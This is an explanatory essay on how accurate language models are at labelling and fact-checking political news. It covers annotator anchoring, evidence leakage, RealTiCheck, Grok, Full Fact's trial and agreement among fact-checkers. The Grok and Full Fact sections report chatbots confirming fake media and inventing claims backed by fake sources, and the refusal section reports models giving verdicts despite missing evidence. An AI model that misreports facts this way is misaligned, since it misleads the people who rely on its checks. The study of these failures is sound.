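People who check a plausible suggestion tend to accept it, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how this affects gold labels in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using more than 7,000 annotations from 410 online workers. The workers mainly tagged 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines, choosing from a list of 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided,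 while others saw themes suggested by a model.

GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the labels of people who had worked unaided, and 0.79 when the same answers were scored against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. When the interface highlighted the suggested tags in advance, all five people agreed on 38 per cent of GPT-4's tags, up from 8 per cent without help. A team that measured quality by agreement would have seen this as an improvement. Seeing the suggestions didn't save people time.

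In the experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 0.62) considerably more than either agreed with unaided people. A majority vote among models can therefore be unanimous because the models interpret a label similarly, and their interpretation may differ from the reviewers'.

Themes in a conversation are more subjective than facts, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts may resist suggestions better than paid crowdworkers do. If a model approves an article that misstates the date of an election, a reviewer who knows the date will presumably overrule it. But a single verdict on a whole article, including its motive and prejudice, is subjective in much the same way as a theme.

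In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to sort short news excerpts into left, centre and right, first alone and then after seeing a GPT-4o label with an explanation. Agreement with the model rose from 61 to 72 per cent. The reference labels were the leanings that the website AllSides gives to each publisher. Where the model's label differed from the reference, the share of participants' answers that matched the reference fell from 26 to 18 per cent. Participants' confidence rose by about the same amount whether or not the model matched the reference. People who got a three-point explanation changed their answer 20 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those who got a one-sentence explanation.

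This study tested judgments of political leaning rather than factuality, and a publisher's rating is an unreliable reference for a 77-word excerpt. But the participants had answered before they saw the model's answer, and some still abandoned their own. The reviewers in *Fact or Fiction?* started from the models' vote. Each model had also been told to produce an explanation, though it isn't clear whether the reviewers saw the explanations. The models probably influenced these reviewers at least as much.

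An easy remedy is to collect the human label first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a speaker's words reveal about the speaker, shows annotators the model's output only after they have made their own judgement. The output is still useful at that point. The project's annotators were rarely wrong when they applied a label, but for many of the labels they found only about half the cases, and the model caught some of the ones they missed. Annotators can then add those cases, and the researchers can still measure the model against the original answers.

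### What a trained classifier adds

Raza and colleagues used their 10,000 labels to train other models, a common reason for wanting thousands of labels. One was RoBERTa, a small model built for understanding text. To classify an article, it turns the words into a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the article is fake. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The trained model classifies an article in about six thousandths of a second.

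RoBERTa reached an F1 of 89.7 per cent on GPT-4's reviewed labels. It reached only 83.6 per cent on a comparison set that gives every article its publisher's reliability rating. Raza and colleagues concluded that the GPT-4 labels are more accurate. I don't think the comparison can show that, because each score measures how well RoBERTa predicts the labels it trained on, whether or not those labels are correct.

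If GPT-4 had marked an article fake whenever it contained an insult, RoBERTa would have learned the rule and scored close to 100 per cent, even though the labels were worthless. Something a little like this may have happened, since the most common words in the articles marked fake include "Russian", "losers", "Putin" and "coward". A classifier that learned to treat insults as a sign of fake news would do well on the rest of that collection, but it would also flag an accurate report of a politician insulting someone.

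### A second model as judge

As a further check, Chatrath and colleagues gave 500 of the articles to two larger models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, and measured how often each agreed with the labels from the five small models. Agreement ranged from 70.8 per cent (GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-8B) to 79.6 per cent (Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3-8B). They used two judges because a model may favour answers from its own family. Llama-3.1-70B did agree with both small Llama models more often than GPT-4o-mini did, by two to three percentage points, but on 500 articles a gap of that size could be chance.

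The paper's description of the judge's task doesn't match the printed prompt. The paper says the judge was asked whether it agreed with an annotation, yes or no. The printed prompt supplies the article, a label and every model's annotation, and tells the judge to pick the model that best fits "the given label and text". If the given label was the gold label, the prompt contained the correct answer.

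The small models agreed with the judges less often than with the gold labels in all ten comparisons. Llama-3-8B, for instance, matched the gold labels on 87.2 per cent of the 500 articles and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, on 76.4 per cent. If GPT-4o-mini was answering yes or no, it must have disagreed with the gold labels on at least one article in ten. These figures don't show whether the judge or the gold labels were right, since the judges couldn't look anything up either.

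### What a model can find in the text

Suppose an article reports that the Senate passed a bill by 52 votes to 47, but the real tally was 51 to 48. The error doesn't affect how well the article reads, so a model that sees only the article can't catch it unless it learned the correct tally in training.

A language model can also use its general knowledge to flag an article that puts Ottawa in Quebec, and it can detect when the third paragraph contradicts the first. But its knowledge of events stops where its training data stop, and political news is mostly about recent events. Meta's documentation for Llama 3 dates the end of the 8B model's training data to March 2023, two months before the earliest article in the collection. That model scored highest of the five, at 89.3 per cent, although its training data could not have included any of the news it was labelling. Llama-3.1-8B, with data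 running to December 2023, scored six to seven points lower, so better knowledge of the news does not explain Llama-3's higher score.

Many of the remaining cues are surface features, such as tone, subject, genre and the kind of outlet that writes this way. They can help because people who fabricate stories often write differently from news agencies, but when the material changes, these cues no longer indicate whether a story is true.

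### Tests on new material

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) reviews results from before modern language models. In 2018, Potthast and colleagues found that writing style could separate highly partisan news from mainstream news fairly well (F1 0.78) but was poor at separating fake news from real news (0.46). The same year, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues trained detectors on several subjects and tested them on one they had left out. The detectors did comparatively well when the omitted subject was politics and badly when it was entertainment.

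Detectors can misjudge both fake and real news that a language model has rewritten. In 2023 Wu, Guo and Hooi had language models rewrite fake news in the style of reputable outlets, and the F1 of leading detectors fell by as much as 38 per cent. The same year, Su and colleagues found that detectors tended to label real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. The second result is more worrying for anyone labelling today's news, because a newsroom that uses a model to tidy its copy could look less truthful.

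*Truth over Tricks* (2025) tests such shortcuts more systematically, covering sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (how predictable a text's wording is to a language model). One half of the test targets misleading patterns that already exist in standard datasets, and the other half uses language models to rewrite articles to obscure the misinformation. According to Lai's summary, detectors did much worse on both.

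Lai tested four models that were current in early 2026: GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model labelled articles real or fake from their text alone. The main comparison used only real articles, 1,421 about celebrities and 379 pieces of hard news from the same collection, so every "fake" label was an error. GPT-5.2 labelled 20.9 per cent of the celebrity stories and 12.1 per cent of the hard news fake, and DeepSeek 17.5 and 7.4 per cent. Claude and Gemini rarely labelled articles in either group fake.

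A model could get low rates like those by judging accurately or by rarely labelling anything fake, and a test on real articles can't distinguish the two. Lai also tested DeepSeek on 347 fake celebrity stories. It caught 51 per cent of them, and it wrongly labelled one in six real stories as fake.

Style alone doesn't seem to explain why the models flag real celebrity news. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 real celebrity stories in the style of hard news, keeping the facts. DeepSeek flagged five stories before the rewrite and five after, and GPT-5.2 flagged 11 before and 16 after. The increase for GPT-5.2 is small enough to be chance, but it could also be the effect that Su and colleagues saw, since a machine wrote the new versions.

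The verdicts were also unstable. Lai asked DeepSeek the same question again about the 249 real celebrity stories it had labelled fake, with the randomness setting at zero. The verdict changed on 94 of them, or 38 per cent. The rate for all articles would be lower, because borderline stories are over-represented in this group. Telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected about half of the errors that persisted, without reducing the share of fakes it caught. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same instruction corrected 3 of 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones.

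Lai sorted 85 of the false accusations from DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 by the reasons the models gave, though a model's stated reason is only more generated text. In about two-fifths, the model objected that nobody could verify claims about someone's private life. In nearly a third, it treated entertainment reporting as unreliable in itself, and some cases showed both. A model without sources can't verify anything, so it ends up calling a report fake because it can't confirm it. Political reporting is also full of claims that are hard to verify, such as two attendees' accounts of what a minister said in a closed meeting.

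## How accurate are models that check claims against evidence?

Language models check claims much more accurately when they can search for evidence than when they rely on memory alone. The size of the improvement is hard to determine because, in many tests, the search can return an existing fact-check of the same claim.

### One claim, from speech to verdict

*Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), a survey that predates modern chatbots, divides the work into finding claims that need checking and then validating them. Later systems add stages but mostly keep this order. In an invented example, a challenger for a state senate seat tells a rally, "It's wonderful to be back in Dayton. Last March the senator voted to cut the rural hospital fund in half. She should be ashamed."

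The program first has to find a claim it can check. In a post that greets its readers, makes a factual claim about a senator, and then calls it a shame, only the middle sentence can be checked. A language model can pick out that sentence and rewrite it to make sense alone, adding the senator's name and the year. If the rewritten version names the wrong senator, the program will check the wrong claim.

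Politicians repeat themselves, so it is also useful to check whether someone has already fact-checked the claim. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) describes this as a step parallel to the main pipeline, in which a program compares the new claim with a database of claims that fact-checkers have judged. Suppose the program finds no match here.

The next step is to search for evidence. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system that combines language models with a web search. According to *AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026), an article on the Polish fact-checking site Sprawdzam To, the program writes five questions for each claim, some of them meant to find evidence against it. For the hospital claim, it might write one question about how the senator voted on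 the budget and another about how much money the fund received before and after. It then takes the first ten search results for each question and cuts the articles into passages.

The model then judges whether each passage supports the claim. Suppose the state's budget table shows the fund falling from $80 million to $44 million, and the official record shows that the senator voted for that budget. Neither document supports the claim by itself, so a program that judges passages one at a time can miss that they support it together. The only passage that fully supports the claim is the challenger's own press release, which is the least useful as evidence because it just repeats the claim word for word.

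The opposite mistake also happens. Sprawdzam To gives the example of a claim about how many people attended a protest. The program finds an article that confirms the protest took place but gives no number, and counts the article as support for the claimed number.

Finally, the program combines the judgements. If ten passages are relevant to the hospital claim and four support it, the claim fails under a majority vote. Arya and colleagues found, to their surprise, that majority voting often did worse than a threshold, which sets how much of the evidence must support a claim before the system labels it supported. With 40 per cent support, the hospital claim would pass a 25 per cent threshold but not a 75 per cent one. The fund fell by 45 per cent, so a human checker would probably call the claim roughly right. If the search finds no relevant evidence, the program should give no verdict.

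Errors add up along such a chain. If each of four stages were right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right about 66 per cent of the time.

Finding evidence seems to be the weakest stage of automated fact-checking. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested nine systems on four datasets of scientific, climate and general web claims. The systems ranged from random guessing to the two best entries in AVeriTeC 2025, an automated fact-checking competition. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when the systems used the correct evidence from the datasets instead of the documents they had found. On the climate claims, models that saw only the claim beat the two AVeriTeC systems, so poor evidence can be worse than none. Performance also varied widely between datasets. The best system on one scientific dataset had a macro F1 of 0.70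 there but 0.31 on the climate claims. None of these datasets is specifically political, so the numbers may not carry over to political claims, but there is no obvious reason why finding evidence would be easier there.

### Fifteen models, six labels

The experiment by DeVerna and colleagues separates how much memory, reasoning, a model's own web search and a prepared database each contribute to checking political claims. The 15 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date. The main results cover 6,137 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2024, about a quarter of the archive, rated on the six-step Truth-O-Meter.

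The table gives macro F1 for eight of the models. The search column shows each model's score with web search on, and the last column shows the ordinary version's score with six documents from the database.

| Model | Memory alone | Own web search | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
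| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |

The models' scores from memory are very low. Picking one of the six ratings at random would give a macro F1 of about 0.16 on these claims, and the two smallest Llama models did slightly worse. PolitiFact rated 31 per cent of the claims False, so a program that always answered "False" would be right more often than GPT-4o, which got 27 per cent. GPT-4o scored low partly because it sometimes answered "Not enough information", which earns no credit, and partly because near misses on the six-rating scale count as errors. When Hoes, Altay and Bermeo merged the ratings into true and false in 2023, an older OpenAI model got nearly 70 per cent of PolitiFact claims right.

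Reasoning models generate lengthy working before they answer. DeVerna and colleagues compared four of them, each with a standard model from the same company. Three did better, by 0.06 on average, and the fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, did 0.03 worse. This is about what one would expect, because reasoning about a claim does not replace knowing the relevant facts, such as the unemployment rate in 2013.

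Web search greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's models but did not help Google's. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.76, while both Gemini models lost a few points. The difference looks more like a fault in Google's product than a limit of web search, because the Gemini models showed little sign of searching. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the Thinking version gave none.

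With the database, nearly every model scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and models improved by an average of 233 per cent over their scores without it.

### Answers that were already there

The database held 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's fact-checking articles. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the summaries and added PolitiFact's verdict in brackets at the end of each one.

A program found relevant summaries by converting the claim and each summary into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning, then fetching the summaries whose numbers were closest to the claim's. The article about the exact claim being checked was among the first six results 98 per cent of the time, and its median rank was first.

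The model was given the claim and six summaries, and 98 times out of 100 one of the summaries ended with the correct rating. It had to recognise which summary was about the claim and copy the rating, so a score of 0.90 is good but not remarkable. The very small Llama model still scored only 0.38. Even the best setup in the study, GPT-4o with both web search and the database (0.92), missed 36 per cent of the Pants on Fire claims. It seems to have labelled most of those False.

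DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, and much less by how they reason over it. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for general readers, makes the stronger claim that the key to better performance is curated evidence rather than smarter models. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Because the database included the verdicts, the results don't show whether a model can weigh a budget table against a press release or can only copy a verdict. A fairer test, which the study didn't include, would remove the matching article from the database and leave the other 24,450 in.

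Models can reliably match a claim to an existing fact-check of the same claim, which is useful because old falsehoods often recur. This catches only misinformation that fact-checkers have already covered. Arya and colleagues cite a finding that only 6.5 per cent of claims matched between Snopes and PolitiFact, two of the best-known US fact-checkers, from 2016 to 2022. A database built from one of them would lack most of the claims the other checked.

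The same doubt hangs over the web search results. GPT-4o's search version gave at least one link in 64 per cent of its answers, and in 46 per cent it linked to the exact PolitiFact article about the claim. In other words, when it cited anything, it cited the answer key about seven times out of ten. Its 0.76 is therefore also largely a score for finding finished fact-checks. (The sources it cited leaned left overall, and still did without PolitiFact.)

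Researchers call it evidence leakage when a system has evidence that is available only because somebody already checked the claim. The fact-check may be in the database, come up in a web search, or be mentioned in a news article that the search finds. It may also be in the training data, but the scores from memory suggest that this helped very little. The models had probably seen many PolitiFact pages and still did about as well as guessing.

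Max Glockner, Yufang Hou and Iryna Gurevych argued in 2022 that the document that would refute a claim often doesn't exist yet, because misinformation spreads when good information is scarce. They said a realistic dataset should contain enough evidence to refute its false claims, and none of that evidence should come from existing fact-checks. No dataset they surveyed met both conditions. They also showed that models trained on one large dataset relied on leaked evidence.

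A claim from PolitiFact's archive shows why the two conditions are so hard to meet together. Facebook posts said that every McDonald's french fry comes exclusively from potatoes grown on farmland that Bill Gates owns, which PolitiFact rated False. Before a fact-checker looked into it, no newspaper would have had any reason to report that McDonald's does not get all its potatoes from Gates. A search on the day the posts appeared would presumably have found articles about Gates's farmland and McDonald's potatoes, but nothing that directly contradicts the claim. A human checker can get around this by calling McDonald's, or by tracing the story to its source and finding that the source never said it. A program that only reads published documents can't call McDonald's and may not try to trace the story.

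One way to keep finished fact-checks out of a test is to use claims so new that hardly anyone can have checked them.

### Claims less than a day old

Arya and colleagues presented RealTiCheck, which checks claims against evidence, at a computer security conference in November 2026. They first ran it on standard benchmarks, where it reached a macro F1 of 0.81. Limiting the evidence to mainstream news raised macro F1 by 5.9 per cent, limiting it to documents relevant to the claim raised it by 14.7 per cent, and doing both raised it by 19.1 per cent. Benchmark claims are old, though, so there has been time for articles about them to appear on the web.

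For the second test, the team hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days and gave them 174 claims, none more than 24 hours old. The checkers and the program both judged whether the evidence available at that moment supported each claim. Deepak Kumar, one of the developers, stresses that the tool does not call claims true or false.

At a threshold of 75 per cent, the program's "supported" verdicts had a precision of 0.88. At 25 per cent, the F1 for "supported" was 0.83. A newsroom can adjust the threshold depending on whether it is more worried about false alarms or missed claims. The professionals initially disagreed with one another on 47 of the 174 claims. On the other 127, the program's F1 was 0.87, which seems to be the source of the "87 per cent" agreement the university advertised. Sprawdzam To noted that the university didn't explain how it got the number, and that F1 and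 percentage agreement are different measures.

These scores are less impressive given how many of the claims had support in the first place. Sprawdzam To reports that, in one of the program's settings, the professionals agreed with 84 per cent of its "supported" answers but disagreed with seven in ten of its "not supported" answers.

Of the claims that RealTiCheck marked as supported, 84 per cent really had support, as did about 70 per cent of the rest. The share of supported claims among all 174 must therefore lie between about 70 and 84 per cent. A program that always answered "supported" would have perfect recall and precision equal to that share, so its F1 would be between about 0.82 and 0.91. RealTiCheck's F1 of 0.83 is near the bottom of that range.

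This calculation assumes that the two figures cover all 174 claims and that there are only two verdicts. It is also approximate, because "seven out of ten" is rounded. The program's precision of 0.88 is higher than any base rate in the range, so it does better than trusting every claim, but only by 4 to 18 percentage points.

The "not supported" category is more worrying. Anyone looking for misinformation would start there, but the professionals thought about seven in ten of its claims had support. The search causes some of these errors. A document may be on a ministry's website before any of the news sites on the program's list mention it. Sprawdzam To gives the example of a rumour that a bridge has closed, which the authorities confirm an hour after the check. "Not supported" was the right answer at the time, but an editor who read it as "false" would have been wrong.

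RealTiCheck handles text in English and drew on US sources, so nothing in the test bears on other languages or on pictures.

### Pictures from a war

Chatbots with web search often get questions about day-old claims, because people ask about whatever they have just seen. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* covers the first days of the conflict in June 2025. By then, X users could tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, under any post and get a public reply. The lab collected about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the war, and nearly half were about verifying something.

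An AI-generated video, supposedly of a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times. Before X attached a Community Note to the post, Grok confirmed in 31 per cent of its replies that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. In other replies it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and it sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. In several replies it cited a real missile attack on the Tel Aviv airport in early May, which had nothing to do with the video.

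Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its appearance, and cited it 67 times to call the video inauthentic. This is evidence leakage in real use. It helped here because the people asking wanted the right answer and did not care who had worked it out, but a test run the next day would have made Grok look much more accurate than it was that night.

Grok did better with a post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said it couldn't verify this. The claim was in text, with no picture to misread.

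Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, set up a more systematic trial in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), Grok and ChatGPT. They asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

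Of the 33 errors, 27 concerned a picture or a video. Most of the models accepted a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described footage of a Corpus Christi procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton. Some of the errors about text alone were serious. When asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

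Publishing the fact-check usually helped, but not always. Grok had attributed an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok's answer left out the remark but contained a new error, that Mamdani was not the mayor.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the programming interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had given links to social media posts when it could have given the image files. The second objection is fair, because a model that can't open an image has to guess what it shows. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tested it. But Google ran that test after Full Fact got in touch, when the fact-checks were presumably already online. Full Fact had already seen several models change their answers after its fact-checks were published.

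An error rate can't be calculated from the trial because Full Fact doesn't state how many questions it asked, and its 39 error entries often cover several models. The errors that the trial shows still occur are mostly about images, which is mildly reassuring for someone labelling written political claims.

### Refusing or erring

It is sensible for a model to give no verdict when evidence is missing, and models differ greatly in how often they do so. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checkers had judged between 2007 and 2024. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3 per cent, but it declined to classify 43 per cent of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, declined 10.4 per cent and was 62.7 per cent accurate.

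The accuracy figure for GPT-4o must refer to the claims it did classify. A model that leaves 43 per cent blank can't get more than 57 per cent of the whole set right. If the same holds for Llama, the results per thousand claims come out like this:

| Per 1,000 claims | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 418 | 562 |
| Wrong | 152 | 334 |
| No verdict | 430 | 104 |

Llama gave 144 more right labels than the "more accurate" model, but also 182 more wrong ones. That might be acceptable to someone who wants a rough picture of a large archive, since the wrong labels may partly cancel out in the totals, but not to someone about to put a public warning on each post. A model can also raise its accuracy by skipping hard claims, so a strict comparison would score the two models only on claims that both answered.

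All the models in the study also made more mistakes on claims phrased as plain facts than on claims phrased as opinions. This is a problem for factuality labelling, which is meant for plain factual statements.

A refusal to rate a claim is useful only when the model lacks the evidence to rate it. DeVerna and colleagues checked whether models refused in the right cases by looking at the roughly 3 per cent of claims in their runs with the database for which the right summary was not retrieved. The models were instructed to answer "Not enough information" when the summaries were irrelevant, but they often gave a rating anyway. Many of the refusals they did make were for claims whose summary they had been given.

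Those few claims deserve more attention than the 0.90 because they are the only ones in the database experiment that resemble new claims no fact-checker has reached. The models tended to answer them anyway.

More recent models have a similar weakness. *Polistemics* (July 2026) tested three leading models on questions about the 2025 German and Dutch elections, varying how clear, noisy and consistent the supplied evidence was. The models reported reliably when the evidence was clear but became unreliable when it was absent, vague or contradictory, and the high average scores hid this. The task was to pass on political information, not to rate claims, but fact-checking systems face the same three problems with evidence, most often in the first hours of a story.

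### What newer models change

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a more recent test on PolitiFact claims, from August 2026, though only of a small model. To detect misleading posts on X automatically, the study used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to give each item a misleadingness score. The test covered 2,159 PolitiFact claims, none rated Half True.

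The researchers had to choose a cut-off to turn the scores into two labels. With a cut-off of 0.86, the macro F1 was 0.70. The model flagged 92 per cent of the false and mostly false claims as misleading, but it also flagged 48 per cent of the true and mostly true ones.

The base rate strongly affects these results too. About 91 per cent of the claims were false or mostly false, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look wrong. A flag is therefore very reliable, with a precision of about 95 per cent, but a pass is unreliable, since the model passed about 150 false claims and only some 105 accurate ones. The paper also reports a second set of scores for PolitiFact claims, with different averages, which rose in the right order from 0.37 for True claims to 0.90 for False ones. With a cut-off of 0.74 on those scores, the model passed 66 per cent of the accurate claims and the macro F1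 was 0.73, but most of the claims it passed were still false. On ordinary political news, where most statements are accurate, many of the claims it flagged would be accurate.

The score of 0.70 isn't comparable to GPT-4o's 0.26, because choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among six. Always answering "misleading" would score 0.48 on this set.

The bigger change is in how systems look for evidence. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes an agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out its own searches over many steps. Caulfield tuned it on a couple of hundred examples, then left it running overnight on 82 new photographs from X.

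One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying a copy of the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy and found that the Xbox edition came out in June 2005. The agent refuted the picture with documents written for other purposes, without needing a published article debunking it. Glockner and colleagues thought the systems of 2022 couldn't do this for most claims.

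In another case, it traced a photograph of the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress to a 2023 picture from a film set, in which he wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. It matched the two by the paper in his hand and a truck's taillight.

Caulfield calls the results brilliant and predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process, though he also writes that the output needs human validation. He doesn't say how many of the 82 checks were right, and he picked the examples he shows, so the post demonstrates what such an agent can do but is poor evidence of how often it succeeds. He says many of the checks relied on older fact-checks, sometimes ten-year-old checks of the same photograph. He considers this normal because human fact-checkers do it constantly.

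Given the agent's results, the scores of the 2024 and 2025 models are a bad guide to what is possible now, at least for claims that leave traces in public documents. Measuring such agents' error rate reliably would require another trial like the RealTiCheck one, with claims less than a day old, professionals who judge them without seeing the agent's answers, and enough unsupported claims that answering "supported" every time would score badly.

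## How often do fact-checkers agree with one another?

Fact-checking organisations rarely contradict one another outright. When two of them check the same claim, they give it the same rating about two-thirds of the time, and many of their differing ratings are only one step apart. Individual checkers who judge the same items separately agree less. Accuracy scores for language models use human verdicts as the correct answers, so these disagreements limit what the scores can show.

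### PolitiFact, The Washington Post and Snopes

In 2018 the political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which awards one to four "Pinocchios" depending on how misleading a statement is. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), who reused her data, explain in an appendix that she collected 1,178 articles from PolitiFact and 325 from the *Post* about statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election, and that two people read the titles and marked which ones covered the same statement. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) reports that the comparison found 77 shared fact-checks, and that the verdicts matched in 49 of them (64 per cent).

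In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee's team compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a site that began by debunking internet rumours. They used a program to look for shared claims in 22,349 articles from 2016 to 2022. It matched 749 Snopes claims with a PolitiFact article, and 521 of the pairs (70 per cent) had the same rating.

Lim's results were close to those of Lee and colleagues, yet Lim's work became known as evidence that fact-checkers disagree, while Lee and colleagues reported a single real contradiction in 749 claims. The difference comes mostly from what the researchers did after the first count.

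### How the researchers matched claims and merged scales

Lim's preliminary version, from 2017, covered 71 statements that both PolitiFact and the *Post* had checked. To compare the scales, she divided each into two verdicts. She separated PolitiFact's True, Mostly True and Half True from everything below, and split the *Post*'s scale between Two and Three Pinocchios. About 20 per cent of the statements then had "completely opposite" ratings. One headline presented this as evidence that fact-checkers can't agree on what is true.

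Alexios Mantzarlis, writing for Poynter (2017), compared the original ratings, before they were split into two groups. No two ratings of the same claim were three or more steps apart on a five-step scale. At least seven of the pairs counted as opposites were adjacent ratings on either side of the cutoff, such as Half True and Three Pinocchios. Glenn Kessler, who ran the *Post*'s Fact Checker, said that the line between Two and Three Pinocchios was fuzzy.

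Lee and colleagues started from a less strict comparison, since they merged Pants on Fire with False. Then they read through the 228 pairs whose ratings differed and sorted them by cause:

| Why the ratings differed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra ratings, such as Miscaptioned or Satire | 98 |
| The two organisations focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
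| One organisation checked earlier, with less evidence | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The contradiction concerned a column by the politician Ben Carson, who wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated a claim about the column Mostly True. PolitiFact pointed out that the word could cover any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

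Some ratings differ only in wording. If Snopes calls a photograph Miscaptioned and PolitiFact calls the claim about it False, they don't disagree. Differences of focus are harder to set aside. Both organisations found that members of Congress had not voted themselves a 21 per cent pay rise in 2022. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. A reader would learn much the same from either article, but a program trained only on the ratings would get two different labels for one claim.

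The matching also affects the result. The program compared the wording of claims, giving more weight to rare words, and counted two claims as the same if their similarity passed a threshold. When Lee and colleagues tested it on Lim's hand-labelled data, a quarter of its matches were wrong. One wrong match paired the claim that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 2021 with the claim that only one person died that day. The two claims got opposite ratings because they contradict each other.

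Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in a second appendix, on the manual review, that they examined only the pairs with different ratings. The 521 pairs that agreed probably also include wrong matches, because two unrelated claims can easily both be rated False. Dropping only the 57 wrong matches found among the disagreements would raise agreement from 70 to 75 per cent. But if a quarter of all 749 matches were wrong, about 130 more would be among the agreements, and dropping those as well would bring the figure back to about 70 per cent.

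Altuncu and colleagues report a similar figure from Brazil, where Lelo found 142 overlapping fact-checks by five organisations during the 2022 presidential election. The verdicts agreed in 97 of them (68 per cent).

### Agreement on falsehood, disagreement on degree

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, treated whether a statement is false and how false it is as separate questions. They took statements Donald Trump made as president that PolitiFact had rated, and searched for them in the *Washington Post*'s database of more than 30,000 false or misleading statements he made in office. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True, only one was in the database.

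The organisations agreed much less on how true or false a statement was. For 109 statements that had both a Truth-O-Meter rating and a Pinocchio rating, the correlation was 0.45, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The organisations agreed almost completely on statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the Pinocchio ratings for its Half True statements were spread almost at random. For example, when Trump said he had won awards on environmental protection, the *Post* gave him Four Pinocchios, its worst standard rating, while PolitiFact gave him Half True because he had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State.

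The near-complete agreement on falsehood deserves some caution. The *Post*'s database held no accurate statements, and 23 per cent of the statements PolitiFact had marked down were missing from it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the *Post* had judged these accurate or never checked them. Markowitz and colleagues also compared 100 PolitiFact ratings with Snopes and FactCheck.org and found no conflict over truth or falsehood, but Snopes had checked only 8 of the statements and FactCheck.org 21.

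Fact-checking organisations rarely check the same claims. Altuncu and colleagues collected about 118,000 fact-checks in English from 39 organisations and found that only 2,977 of some 114,000 distinct claims had been checked by more than one organisation. Their matching program is designed to avoid false matches, so it must miss some real ones, but the true share is surely small. The claims that several organisations check are the popular ones, and a viral hoax may well be easier to judge than a senator's statement about the deficit. Lee and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Marietta and colleagues in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

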